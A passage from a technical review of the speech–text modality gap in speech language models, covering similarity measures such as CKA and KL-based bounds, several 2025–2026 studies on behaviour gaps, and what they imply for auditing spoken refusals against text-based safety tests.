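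*COMET* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this more complicated kind. It studied general audio with captions, such as a street recording described as traffic and birdsong, not speech with transcripts. Its main model was a version of CLAP, which matches sounds with text as CLIP matches pictures with text.

They first subtracted the averages. Then they looked for pairs of directions, $u$ among the text vectors and $v$ among the audio vectors, along which captions and their clips vary together. With the centered text vectors as the rows of a matrix $T$ and the matching audio vectors as the rows of $A$, the best pair maximises

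$$(Tu)^\top(Av)$$

The next pair does the same at right angles to the first, and so on through all 1,024 dimensions. Each audio vector then splits into three parts:

$$a=\bar a+\sum_{j\le100}\hat a_j v_j+\sum_{j>100}\hat a_j v_j$$

A clip's representation can be split into three parts: the audio average, a part shared with text, and a part specific to audio. The axes of the shared part often have a recognisable subject. One separates out captions about traffic and birds, another captions about people talking, and another captions about machinery. Beyond about 100 axes, captions and clips hardly vary together, so what remains is specific to each modality. This remainder is not negligible, since for clips it had an average length of 0.30, compared with 0.78 for the shared part. The text and audio averages were 0.49 apart.

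To find out which parts matter, the team trained a captioning model on text embeddings and then gave it audio embeddings. The scores below measure how closely its captions matched human-written ones on two audio datasets.

| Treatment of the vectors | Clotho | AudioCaps |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17.6 | 23.3 |
| Audio average shifted to the text average | 20.7 | 30.4 |
| Only the 100 shared axes kept | 27.5 | 40.6 |
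| Caption writer trained on audio, no correction needed | 26.8 | 40.3 |

Shifting the average recovered roughly a third of the shortfall on Clotho and two fifths on AudioCaps. Keeping only the shared axes recovered all of it. This second method also puts both modalities into common coordinates, which matters because even the shared text and audio axes don't line up exactly.

A transcript omits the voice much as a caption omits acoustic detail, so vocal cues might end up in the audio-specific part of a speech vector, though *COMET* doesn't test this. If they do, discarding that part would make speech behave more like text by removing the vocal evidence that the caller is a child.

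### What each score detects

Which of these differences a researcher finds depends on the score they use. The table uses the two written sentences from the toy example and changes the spoken ones in different ways. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is explained below.

| Spoken vectors | Difference of means | Matched cosine | Matched distance | Matched minus mismatched cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
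| Same as text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Text plus $(0,0,2)$ | 2 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Text, doubled | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Text with the first two numbers swapped | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | −1 | 1 |
| $(0.5,0.5,0)$ for both sentences | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | undefined |

The difference of means detects the offset but misses the two worst failures, because the speech and text means agree in both. In the swapped case, each recording has exactly the vector of the wrong sentence. In the last row, the speech encoder no longer distinguishes between the sentences.

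Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it doesn't detect the doubling. It is also higher for the last row than for the offset, although only the offset preserves the difference between the sentences. If every vector lies in a narrow cone (the cone effect), even unrelated inputs have high cosine similarity. A score of 0.9 between a recording and its transcript means little when mismatched pairs score 0.88.

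Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, does detect the doubling, but it has no fixed scale. A distance of 2 is large between vectors of length 1 and small between vectors of length 500, so distances from different layers or models aren't directly comparable.

Subtracting the average cosine of mismatched pairs from that of matched pairs corrects for the cone and reveals both the swap and the lost distinction. *COMET* reports a healthy difference between paired text and audio axes, where matching captions and clips had an average similarity of about 0.19 in absolute value, against 0.04 for mismatched ones. But a constant offset can leave this score well above zero, as in the second row, while a text-trained detector fails on every harmful recording.

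CKA compares arrangements instead of positions. Put the speech vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the corresponding text vectors in the rows of $Y$. Then $K=XX^\top$ is a table of how similar each speech vector is to every other speech vector, and $L=YY^\top$ is the same for text. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables after centering, which the matrix $H$ performs:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle HKH,\,HLH\rangle_F}{\lVert HKH\rVert_F\,\lVert HLH\rVert_F}$$

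The subscript $F$ means that the formula treats each table as one long list of numbers. CKA falls when items that are neighbours in text lie far apart in speech. With only two items, CKA is always 1 if it is defined, but the first four rows of the table would give 1 for any number of sentences. Offsets, uniform scaling and rotations don't affect CKA, which makes it useful for comparing separate networks, whose axes have no common meaning. In a shared space, though, the next component receives the actual numbers, and a swap that CKA ignores would make that component answer the wrong question.

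### Pairing many speech vectors with few words

All these scores require one speech vector for each text vector. Averaging each sequence into a single vector makes this possible but loses detail. At the input layer, it also loses word order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average.

Hsu and colleagues used dynamic time warping instead. They computed the cosine between every speech vector, or frame, and every text token, then found the best path through this grid that never moves backward in time. Suppose four frames have these cosines with the words "not safe":

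| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "safe" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Matching each frame to its most similar word would match frame 4 to "not", but time warping requires the matches to follow the order of the words. If the distance between a frame and a word is one minus their cosine similarity, the path with the smallest total distance matches frames 1 and 2 to "not" and frames 3 and 4 to "safe", for a total of 1.1. The researcher then averages the frames matched to each word and can compute CKA over the resulting pairs.

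An alignment path chosen for high similarity might exaggerate how well the two sequences match, and it depends on the layer used to compute the cosines. Hsu and colleagues therefore computed the path once for each item, at a layer where the results were stable, and reused it for all the other layers. They also compared the results with a baseline that shuffled the text positions. In the middle layers of two models, CKA was about 0.09 to 0.13 above this baseline, even when they matched each word with a single frame, without averaging.

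Requiring the matched speech frames to follow the order of the text seems reasonable, because they mostly do so without the requirement. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, matched each text token to its most similar speech frame, with no constraint on order. Across the speech LLMs they trained, the order of those frames had an average rank correlation of 0.85 with the order of the tokens, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

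### Speech and text inside translation models and speech LLMs

The size of the gap also depends on where in the system a researcher measures it. In *Cross-modal Contrastive Learning for Speech Translation*, Ye, Wang and Li (2022) studied a model that sends both speech and text through one shared encoder. They used cosine similarity to search for each recording's transcript. With vectors from before the shared encoder, the search succeeded 9.4 percent of the time, rising to 88.6 percent after they added a contrastive loss at that point. With vectors from after the encoder, it succeeded 94.7 percent of the time without the extra loss and 95.0 percent with it. By this measure, the original model had a large gap at the encoder's input and almost none at its output. The extra loss did improve English-German translation, from 27.1 to 28.3 BLEU.

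Lee and colleagues compared the difference between speech and text with the difference between languages. They analysed SONAR, Meta's Seamless translation model and the speech LLM SALMONN in 30 languages. Their score, SVCCA, reduces each set of vectors to its main directions and measures how strongly the best-matching combinations of those directions correlate. Like CKA, it is unaffected by offsets and rotations, but it is also unaffected by stretching along particular axes.

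In Seamless and SALMONN, a written sentence was nearly always more similar to its written translation in some other language than to a recording of itself. By this measure, the modality gap is larger than the language gap, but the comparison favours translations because it uses only the closest of 29 languages. Similarity was measured with SVCCA, which ignores constant offsets, so mean-centering couldn't have removed the gap. In SONAR the result was reversed for most languages, as expected of a system trained to give recordings and their transcripts similar representations.

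Similarity between speech and text generally rose through the layers of all three models after an early dip. In SALMONN, it levelled off and fell slightly near the end, where the model prepares its text output. Languages with less training data had lower similarity throughout, so a close match between English speech and text is weak evidence of a close match in those languages, even within the same model.

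Xiang and colleagues measured how the lengths and directions of the vectors change, which SVCCA can't show. They built eight speech LLMs from four language models: Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 at 3 billion and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. Each used OpenAI's Whisper encoder and a small projector. For each language model, they trained one version in full and another with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They trained on about 637,000 synthetic spoken instructions with written replies.

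Xiang and colleagues compared the average speech vector with the average text vector at every layer. Both the cosine similarity and the Euclidean distance between the averages rose with depth in every model. Both can rise together if the vectors get longer. At an early layer the averages might be $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, with a cosine of 0.6 and a distance of 0.89. Later they might be $(10,0)$ and $(8,6)$, with a cosine of 0.8 and a distance of 6.3. Xiang and colleagues interpret the growing distance as a sign that the model keeps features specific to each modality. It could also be a side effect of longer vectors, since distance grows with length even if the angle stays the same.

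The same models scored on average 16.5 points lower with speech than with text on 4,947 prompts from VoiceBench, a set of tests for voice assistants. Among models trained with LoRA, average cosine similarity accounted for 75 percent of the variation in this behaviour gap ($R^2=0.75$). Using the most similar frame for each token raised this to 81 percent. For fully trained models, average cosine similarity accounted for only 39 percent.

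These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each data point is a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training, and each model contributed several. As training goes on, speech and text vectors become more similar and the behaviour gap tends to shrink, so similarity and the gap would correlate even if neither affected the other. The gap can also shrink because a model gets worse at text. Between the first and last checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, the gap fell from 40.9 to 19.0 points, and nearly a quarter of that reduction came from a drop in the text score.

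To test for a causal effect, Xiang and colleagues edited the speech vectors while the models answered spoken questions. One edit turned a speech vector to the direction of the matching text token's vector. The other kept the speech vector's direction but gave it the text vector's length. They applied each edit either to the three worst-matched tokens or to all tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

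| Model | Text | Speech | Direction, worst three | Direction, all | Length, worst three | Length, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 43.6 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 47.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, full | 41.1 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, LoRA | 53.2 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 42.9 | 40.0 |

Changing the direction helped in five of eight cases and made no difference in one. In the best case, it closed about half of the behaviour gap. Both versions of the edit hurt the fully trained Llama model. Matching the lengths hurt in seven of eight cases, so the models seem to rely on the difference in length, or at least it harms them less than removing it does.

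The direction edit takes information from the text version of the question, which makes its successes hard to interpret. Asked aloud what people speak in Brittany, one model answered about Britain. After the edit it correctly answered Breton. The edit brought the speech vectors closer to the text vectors, but it also supplied the word that the model had misheard. Not every success was of this kind. A model that had plainly understood a question about the biggest wasp named the wrong species until the researchers edited the directions of three vectors. (After the length edit, it answered with the Great Barrier Reef.)

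The effect was much smaller in Qwen2-Audio, which has a different training history. The cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between its speech and text representations also rose with depth, but correcting the direction of the three worst-matched tokens raised its accuracy on spoken questions only from 35.1 to 36.0 percent. Its accuracy on text questions was 58.8 percent.

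## When similar representations produce the same answers

When Xiang and colleagues turned speech vectors toward the matching text vectors, some spoken answers improved and others got worse. Making vectors more alike therefore doesn't reliably make answers more alike. But if speech and text put a model into nearly the same internal states, with nearly the same frequencies, the model is mathematically guaranteed to refuse at nearly the same rate for both. This guarantee is the best theoretical case for testing in text.

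### A limit on the difference in behaviour

Suppose an auditor gives a model a set of prompts as text and again as speech, and records its internal state at some point in each run. Let $Q(z)$ be the share of text runs that reach state $z$, and $P(z)$ the share of speech runs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

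The KL divergence of the speech distribution from the text distribution is 0 when the two are the same. It has no upper limit, and is infinite if speech ever leads to a state that text never does. If there are only two states, and text leads to each half the time while speech leads to the first 60 percent of the time, the divergence is $0.6\ln 1.2+0.4\ln 0.8\approx 0.02$.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, apply a standard bound to this quantity. Let $p$ be the share of spoken prompts that produce some behaviour, such as a refusal, and $q$ the share of written prompts that do. If $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\le\delta$, then

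$$|p-q|\le\sqrt{\delta/2}$$

The derivation takes two steps. The data-processing inequality states that running the same later computation on both distributions can't increase their divergence. The same weights turn a state into an answer whether the prompt was spoken or written, so the probability of an answer given a state cancels out of the ratio $P/Q$. The divergence between states and answers taken together is therefore the same as the divergence between states alone. Ignoring the state and looking only at the answer throws away information that could tell speech runs from text runs, which can only lower the divergence. So does ignoring everything about the answer except whether it is a refusal. What remains is

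$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le\delta$$

The other step is to show that the left side is at least $2(p-q)^2$, which is Pinsker's inequality. Both expressions and their slopes are 0 at $p=q$. The slope of the left side increases with respect to $p$ at a rate of $1/(p(1-p))$, which is at least 4, while the slope of $2(p-q)^2$ increases at a rate of 4, so the left side never falls below $2(p-q)^2$. Hence $2(p-q)^2\le\delta$, which rearranges to the bound.

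| Divergence $\delta$ | Largest possible difference in a behaviour's rate |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.22 | 33 percentage points |
| 2 or more | 100 percentage points, so no information |

The two-state example nearly reaches the limit. If the model refuses in the first state and complies in the second, it refuses 60 percent of spoken prompts and 50 percent of written ones.

Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open-weight speech LLM, at 0.02 and 0.22 on two sets of prompts and 3.33 on a third. For another model, InteractiveOmni, all three estimates were above 3. The researchers were studying attacks, and found that prompts which draw unsafe answers as text often do so as speech too, especially where the estimated divergence is low.

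The bound also works in the other direction. If a model gives harmful answers to 2 percent of written prompts and $\delta$ is 0.02, it gives them to at most 12 percent of spoken ones, which still allows a sixfold increase. For rare behaviours, an auditor would do better to solve the logarithmic inequality from which the simple bound is derived, which limits the spoken rate to about 5.4 percent. For the simple bound to limit the increase to one percentage point, $\delta$ would have to be 0.0002.

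### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the recorded state includes everything the later computation uses. The final layer's vector at the last position determines only the first token of the answer, so comparing that vector alone is not enough. To produce the second token, the model's attention layers also use the stored vectors for every position in the prompt. Two runs with the same final-layer vector at the last position can therefore both begin with "I", after which one continues with "can't help" and the other with "would start by".

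Recording all the stored vectors makes the bound useless. For a spoken prompt, they include the vectors of the audio, which no typed prompt produces. The complete state therefore always distinguishes speech from text, and the divergence is infinite. A small $\delta$ requires recording only part of the state, and it then limits only the behaviour that part determines. The exception is a cascade with a perfect transcript, where the language model receives the same input either way and $\delta$ is 0.

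The bound also applies only to a rate over a whole set of prompts. In the earlier toy case, each of two recordings had exactly the vector of the other's sentence. Speech and text then produce the same two states equally often, so $\delta$ is 0, although the model responds to the wrong sentence both times. If one sentence was harmful and the other harmless, the model would answer the harmful recording and refuse the harmless one without changing its overall refusal rate. An auditor has to compute $\delta$ separately for harmful and harmless prompts to rule this out. The bound doesn't limit a difference in accuracy either, because whether "yes" is correct depends on the question.

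Nobody can observe $\delta$ directly, and an estimate of it is not an upper limit. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell speech vectors from text vectors and computed the divergence from its confidence. If an optimal classifier gives a vector the probability $s$ of having come from speech, then $P/Q=s/(1-s)$. But they first cut the final-layer vectors down to 15 components, which can only reduce the divergence, by the data-processing inequality. They then used logistic regression, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, so a low estimate may just mean that the classifier was too weak to find the difference. Suppose the text vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the speech vectors are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. No straight line separates them, so logistic regression would give every vector a probability of one half, and the estimate would be 0 even though the true divergence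 is infinite.

A high $\delta$ isn't evidence of a behaviour gap either. Speech and text can produce entirely different states that result in the same behaviour, as in the earlier example of two vectors at right angles that both led to a refusal.

### Four speech LLMs on matched questions

The bound doesn't determine how much accuracy changes, so the change has to be measured. Hsu and colleagues gave four open-weight speech LLMs the same questions as text and as speech. The questions came from SpeechMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BBH, a set of 1,000 reasoning puzzles in four categories. In both benchmarks, the words alone determine the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Omni and for a cascade built around it.

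| Input | SpeechMMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Speech | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| Transcript (cascade) | 59.2 | 67.4 |

On BBH the behaviour gap is 12.8 points, and the cascade recovers 7.5 of them. For many of the lost questions, then, the recording contained the words and the model could reason about them, but the model failed when it had to work directly from the audio. On SpeechMMLU the cascade is 11 points worse than direct speech, even though a sample of its transcripts had a word error rate of only 3.3 percent. Using a transcript changes the form of the input and adds errors, and Hsu and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects.

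Billa hypothesized that a speech LLM should behave like a cascade built around the same language model when the voice adds nothing to the answer. Qwen2.5-Omni differs from its cascade in both directions here, even though the voice adds nothing.

Most of the loss on BBH comes from one category. In a separate run that allowed longer answers, the model scored 71.9 percent overall from text and 59.7 percent from speech.

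| Category | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Order of adjectives | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Following directions | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 64.8 | 56.8 |
| Web-of-lies | 89.6 | 52.0 |

A Web-of-lies puzzle is a chain of claims about who is lying. For example, Jamey tells the truth, Raymond says that Jamey lies, Audrie says that Raymond lies, and so on. The model has to judge whether the last person tells the truth. Each answer is yes or no, so 52 percent is barely better than guessing. The names may contribute to the low score, because one misheard name breaks the chain. In a sample of transcripts, Whisper, the recogniser in the cascade, had a word error rate of 9.7 percent on Web-of-lies and about 3 percent on each of the other categories. An auditor who had tested only the questions about directions would have found no behaviour gap.

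Total scores also hide how often the model's results differ between speech and text. In a third run, with identical instructions for both forms, the model got 508 of the 1,000 puzzles right in both, 233 right only from text, 107 right only from speech, and 152 wrong in both. Accuracy was 12.6 points lower from speech, but the model got 340 puzzles right in only one form.

When Hsu and colleagues played the same recordings 1.2 times faster, without changing the pitch, the model corrected 151 answers and got 129 wrong that it had previously got right. Since a small change in speed affected 280 puzzles, the same general fragility could account for many of the 340 disagreements between speech and text, and they shouldn't all be attributed to the difference between the two. Fragility doesn't readily explain the net loss, however, because faster playback raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, a change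 small enough to be chance. An audit therefore needs to compare text with several recordings of each prompt, because a single recording can't show whether the model is responding to speech in general or to one particular reading.

### Aligned in the middle layers, different at the end

Hsu and colleagues then looked for where speech and text representations diverge inside the models. They compared every pair of layers using CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the speech and text representations differed in the first ten layers and became similar in roughly layers 10 to 21 of 28. MiniCPM-o showed the same pattern.

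Those comparisons used word positions within a question. Comparing whole questions gave weaker evidence. The team checked whether CKA rose more when each recording was paired with its own text than with the text of another question of the same type. On SpeechMMLU, the rise was 0.03 larger with the matching text in Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.05 larger in MiniCPM-o, but on BBH the difference was close to zero. BBH puzzles in the same category closely resemble each other, so this comparison may have little to detect.

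To follow the answer as it forms, they took each layer's vector at the point where the model is about to begin its reply and ran it through the model's last step, which converts vectors into scores for words. They kept only the scores of the candidate answers and turned them into probabilities. The answer margin is the probability of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, the margin is 0.4 when "yes" is right and −0.4 when "no" is right.

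The team averaged the margins over the last six layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and subtracted the speech margin from the text margin:

| BBH puzzles | Number | Text margin minus speech margin |
|---|---|---|
| Right only from text | 233 | +0.135 |
| Right only from speech | 107 | −0.230 |

The difference between the two rows is 0.365, with a 95 percent interval from 0.287 to 0.443. Hsu and colleagues call it the crossover contrast because the form with the larger margin switches between the two groups.

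Part of this result is almost true by definition. If puzzles are sorted by which form, speech or text, gave the right answer, that form should favour the right answer more strongly just before the output. Where the margins diverge is more informative. Speech and text are most alike in the middle layers, and their margins diverge after that, so the similarity in the middle didn't ensure the same answer at the end. However, the divergence may start earlier than the margins show. The model's last step is built to decode the last layer, and it may be unable to decode an answer from a middle layer.

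In MiniCPM-o, the text margin was also larger for questions the model got right only from text. But the speech margin stayed positive on average, so by this measure the model leaned toward the right answer even when its reply to the spoken question was marked wrong. Some of these replies were probably marked wrong because the scoring program couldn't read their format, a problem that affected between 17 and 33 percent of the model's replies, depending on the benchmark and input.

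Attention is the step in which a model weighs the vectors at earlier positions to compute the current one. When Qwen2.5-Omni was about to answer a SpeechMMLU question, it spread its attention more widely over speech than over text. In the last six layers, 90 percent of the attention covered a median of 3.7 times as many positions for speech as for text. To test for a causal effect, the researchers sharpened the attention that these layers paid to speech. They raised each weight to the power $1/0.6$ and rescaled the results so that the total stayed the same. This shifts attention toward the positions with the largest weights. For example, weights in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13.

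In this test the model had to reply with the letter X or Y. The team varied which letter stood for which answer and the order of the instructions, which gave four conditions. Sharpening attention in late layers widened the gap between the scores of X and Y in every condition, by 0.008 to 0.033. The same edit in middle layers clearly widened the gap in only one condition. Spreading out the attention paid to text in late layers narrowed the gap in all four.

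Hsu and colleagues claim only that late attention affects how firmly the model prefers one letter to the other. Their results don't show that sharper attention produces better answers. With speech, the model kept the same underlying answer after the letters were swapped in only 74 percent of cases under one order of instructions and 60 percent under the other, so a firmer preference for a letter isn't necessarily a firmer preference for the answer it stands for. Attention also wasn't noticeably more scattered on the spoken questions that the model got wrong. The experiment therefore leaves open whether scattered attention causes any of the behaviour gap.

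### Two types of failure

The four models don't fail in the same way. The gaps in the table are text accuracy minus speech accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Speech–text similarity in middle layers | SpeechMMLU gap | BBH gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Clear | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| MiniCPM-o | Clear | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Broad, not specific to particular layers | about 59 | about 12 |
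| Qwen2-Audio | Absent | 43.1 | 2.2 |

Hsu and colleagues call the pattern in Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o "Decision Instability", because the vectors align but the answers still diverge. They call the pattern in Qwen2-Audio "Representation Failure". That model's CKA on SpeechMMLU never rose above 0.07 in the middle layers, and its accuracy on the spoken questions was below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers place LLaMA-Omni between the two.

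The similarity column does not predict either column of gaps. LLaMA-Omni has high similarity across most pairs of layers and the largest gap of all, though formatting contributes to that gap. In a rerun on 300 questions per benchmark, the scoring program could not read 114 of its replies to speech. Qwen2-Audio has the least similarity and the smallest gap on BBH, but only because it does no better than guessing in either modality. In the same rerun, it scored 42 percent on BBH from text and 49 percent from speech, on puzzles with two possible answers. A small behaviour gap can mean that a model handles speech well or that it handles text badly, so an audit has to report both scores to show which is the case.

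The adjustment to Qwen2.5-Omni described earlier suggests the same conclusion. Matching the averages and spreads of the model's speech vectors to those of its text vectors closed the representation gap as measured by those statistics, but lowered its accuracy on spoken BBH puzzles by more than 15 points.

The results above come from questions that can be answered from the words alone. For contrast, Hsu and colleagues used MMSU, a benchmark on which stress, intonation, pauses, emotion or background sound can matter. On its 2,420 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text-only prompts, and MiniCPM-o scored 26.9 points higher. On questions about homophones, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 97.0 percent with speech and 26.7 percent with text. Unreadable replies don't explain most of the difference. Qwen2.5-Omni gave 257 unreadable replies to text prompts and 1 to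 speech, which could explain at most 11 of its 34 points. MiniCPM-o gave 4 to text prompts.

The team measured the accuracy gaps using synthetic prompts and open models of around 7 billion parameters, so the gaps may not hold for natural conversation or larger commercial systems. They tested the attention edit on only one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, and one benchmark, BBH. They also point out that speech training data may contain less reasoning than text training data, which could weaken a model's handling of speech whatever its architecture. Testing this possibility requires models trained on different data.

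### Training data and the behaviour gap

Apple researchers ran such a test. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, trained many versions of a speech LLM from the same text model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measured two things that could go wrong. Forgetting is the change in how the model handles text after speech training. Misalignment is the difference between its response to text and its response to the same content with parts of it spoken. Both are KL divergences between predictions of the next word. With $\pi_0$ for the original text model and $\pi$ for the speech LLM, summed over a large sample of passages,

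$$F=\sum \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{text})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\text{text})\big)$$

$$M=\sum \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\text{text})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\text{speech})\big)$$

$M$ compares outputs, not internal vectors, so computing it doesn't require choosing which part of the state to record. It also compares matched passages one at a time, so swapped sentences would raise $M$.

Among versions trained on natural speech, misalignment predicted accuracy on spoken questions well ($R^2=0.75$), and also accounting for forgetting improved the prediction little. Most of the behaviour gap in these models therefore came from handling speech differently from text rather than from damage to the underlying language model.

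The usual training method, predicting the next word of a speech corpus, made misalignment worse as training went on. Distillation reduced it. In distillation, the original text model reads the transcript, the speech LLM receives the same passage with stretches of audio in it, and training penalises differences between their predictions. The range of topics also mattered. Natural speech corpora cover far fewer subjects than the web text used to train language models, and distillation on a spoken version of broad web text reduced misalignment further.

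SALAD, the resulting method, first uses distillation to train on about 142,000 hours of natural speech. It then finds the topics on which the speech LLM differs most from the text model and adds synthetic speech about them, equal to 1 percent of the natural speech. The gaps below, averaged over six benchmarks, compare the original model given text with each system given speech, so they include any loss from forgetting.

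| System | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD, natural speech only | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| SALAD, with added topics | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Cascade | 2.5 | 2.2 |

On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the smaller model's gap fell from 16.3 to 5.1 points. Synthetic speech on randomly chosen topics helped less, leaving accuracy at 71.9 percent instead of 76.7. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, the gap was only 0.3 points before the extra data, so there was little to close. These results support the suspicion that some of the behaviour gap comes from a lack of spoken training data on particular subjects. This explanation is incomplete, because the larger model still had a gap of 13.9 points on OpenBookQA after the same training.

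Uneven topic coverage in speech data is a practical problem for audits. A speech LLM may match its text scores on everyday requests but fall short on chemistry or medicine, where technical terms are common in print but rare in speech corpora. An average over general questions would understate the gap on the subjects that matter most for safety.

### Rewarding similar vectors and similar answers

If dissimilar vectors caused the behaviour gap, training a model to make them alike should help at least as much as training it to give similar answers. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. Every version of the model received a reward for correct answers. Some received more when their internal vectors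 during spoken questions resembled those during written ones, averaged over the reasoning and across all layers. Others received more when the answers to the spoken and written questions had similar meanings, as judged by a separate embedding model. The table gives accuracy on spoken questions, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Reward | Phi-4-MM | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 73.2 | 77.1 |
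| Plus similar vectors | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| Plus similar answers | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Plus both | 79.6 | 76.8 |

Rewarding similar answers led to higher accuracy than rewarding similar vectors in both models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, rewarding similar vectors slightly lowered accuracy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to forcing the model to treat speech too rigidly like text. The test had about 3,500 questions, so chance could explain the small differences in Qwen2.5-Omni's results. Chance is a less likely explanation in Phi-4-MM, where rewarding similar answers had an advantage of nearly 3 points.

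Two simpler results from the same experiments are more informative about the cause. Before any of this training, Phi-4-MM scored 78.1 percent from text and 63.2 from speech. Just asking it to reason step by step raised its speech score to 70.1, while its text score barely moved. Reinforcement learning on written questions alone raised the speech score to 76.9. Neither change improved the model's ability to recognize words. When the team had it transcribe recordings after each kind of training, its word error rate stayed at about 4.2 percent. Much of the original 15-point gap must therefore have come from the model making poor use of words it had recognized, rather than from missing words.

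Wang and colleagues report that, on speech input, their best version of Phi-4-MM recovers just over 100 percent of the original text model's accuracy. Its text score also rose, to 83.6 percent, which leaves a behaviour gap of 4 points between speech and text. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise full recovery for a model that still performs worse on speech than on text.

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X-OPD*, also train on answers. They report that standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't close the gap. Ordinary distillation shows the student model only good answers, so the student doesn't practice recovering from its own mistakes. *X-OPD* instead has a text model grade the speech LLM's own attempts word by word, which the paper reports narrows the gap considerably on complex tasks.

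### Giving the language model text again

Changing the input can also shrink the gap. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TextPro-SLM, in which a modified version of Whisper first transcribes the speech. The language model receives the transcript as ordinary text tokens, preceded by a single vector that summarises how the speaker sounded. To make that vector informative, the team trained the modified Whisper to rebuild the sound of the recording from the transcript and its own internal vectors. The design is close to a cascade with one extra input. The table compares systems of about 7 billion parameters.

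| System | Average gap, general questions | Average gap, spoken mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| TextPro-SLM | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.1 | 19.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3.5 | 29.2 |
| Cascade | 4.3 | not reported |
| SALAD | 7.1 | not reported |

Text-like input only partly explains the low figure. When Cui and colleagues gave the same transcripts to an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was 3.6 points. When they trained the model to recognise emotion, age and other vocal traits but left out distillation, the gap was 13.3 points. Distillation thus prevented a large loss that the other training would have caused, even though the words arrived as text. It may also have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general, because the training set included a multiple-choice quiz. The gap uses the original text model as its baseline, so any such improvement would shrink it without making speech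 and text more alike.

The mathematics column matters more for judging older results. Qwen2.5-Omni's gap is six times as large on mathematics as on general questions, and it reaches 32.6 points on college mathematics. Small errors have more chances to accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, as in a Web-of-lies puzzle. A small average gap on general-knowledge questions is therefore poor evidence that a model's longer reasoning carries over from text to speech.

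With that one extra vector, TextPro-SLM chose the right age group for 65 percent of speakers and the right emotion for 61 percent of recordings in multiple-choice tests. On average over four vocal traits, it beat every other system the team tested. An auditor therefore can't treat it as a plain cascade. The words reach the language model in the same form as typed text, but the model's weights have changed, and it can also react to the vector, which no typed prompt contains.

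Producing speech can also change a model's answers. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same spoken question and compares the model's answers when it only writes with the text it produces when it also speaks. The "output-mode gap" is the accuracy lost when the model also speaks. All the benchmark scores from SALAD and TextPro-SLM come from written answers, so they don't include this loss. An audit of a product that speaks its answers therefore has to test it with speech output on.

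## How harmful speech is detected and refused inside a model

Phi-4-MM got many spoken questions wrong although it had recognised the words. A speech model could likewise recognise the words of a dangerous request and still fail to refuse it. A speech LLM usually inherits its refusals from a text model that was trained to decline such requests before the audio encoder was added. A text safety test can predict how the voice mode behaves only if that training also works on speech. The training could fail on speech because the model doesn't detect that a spoken request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway.

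### A harm detector on internal vectors

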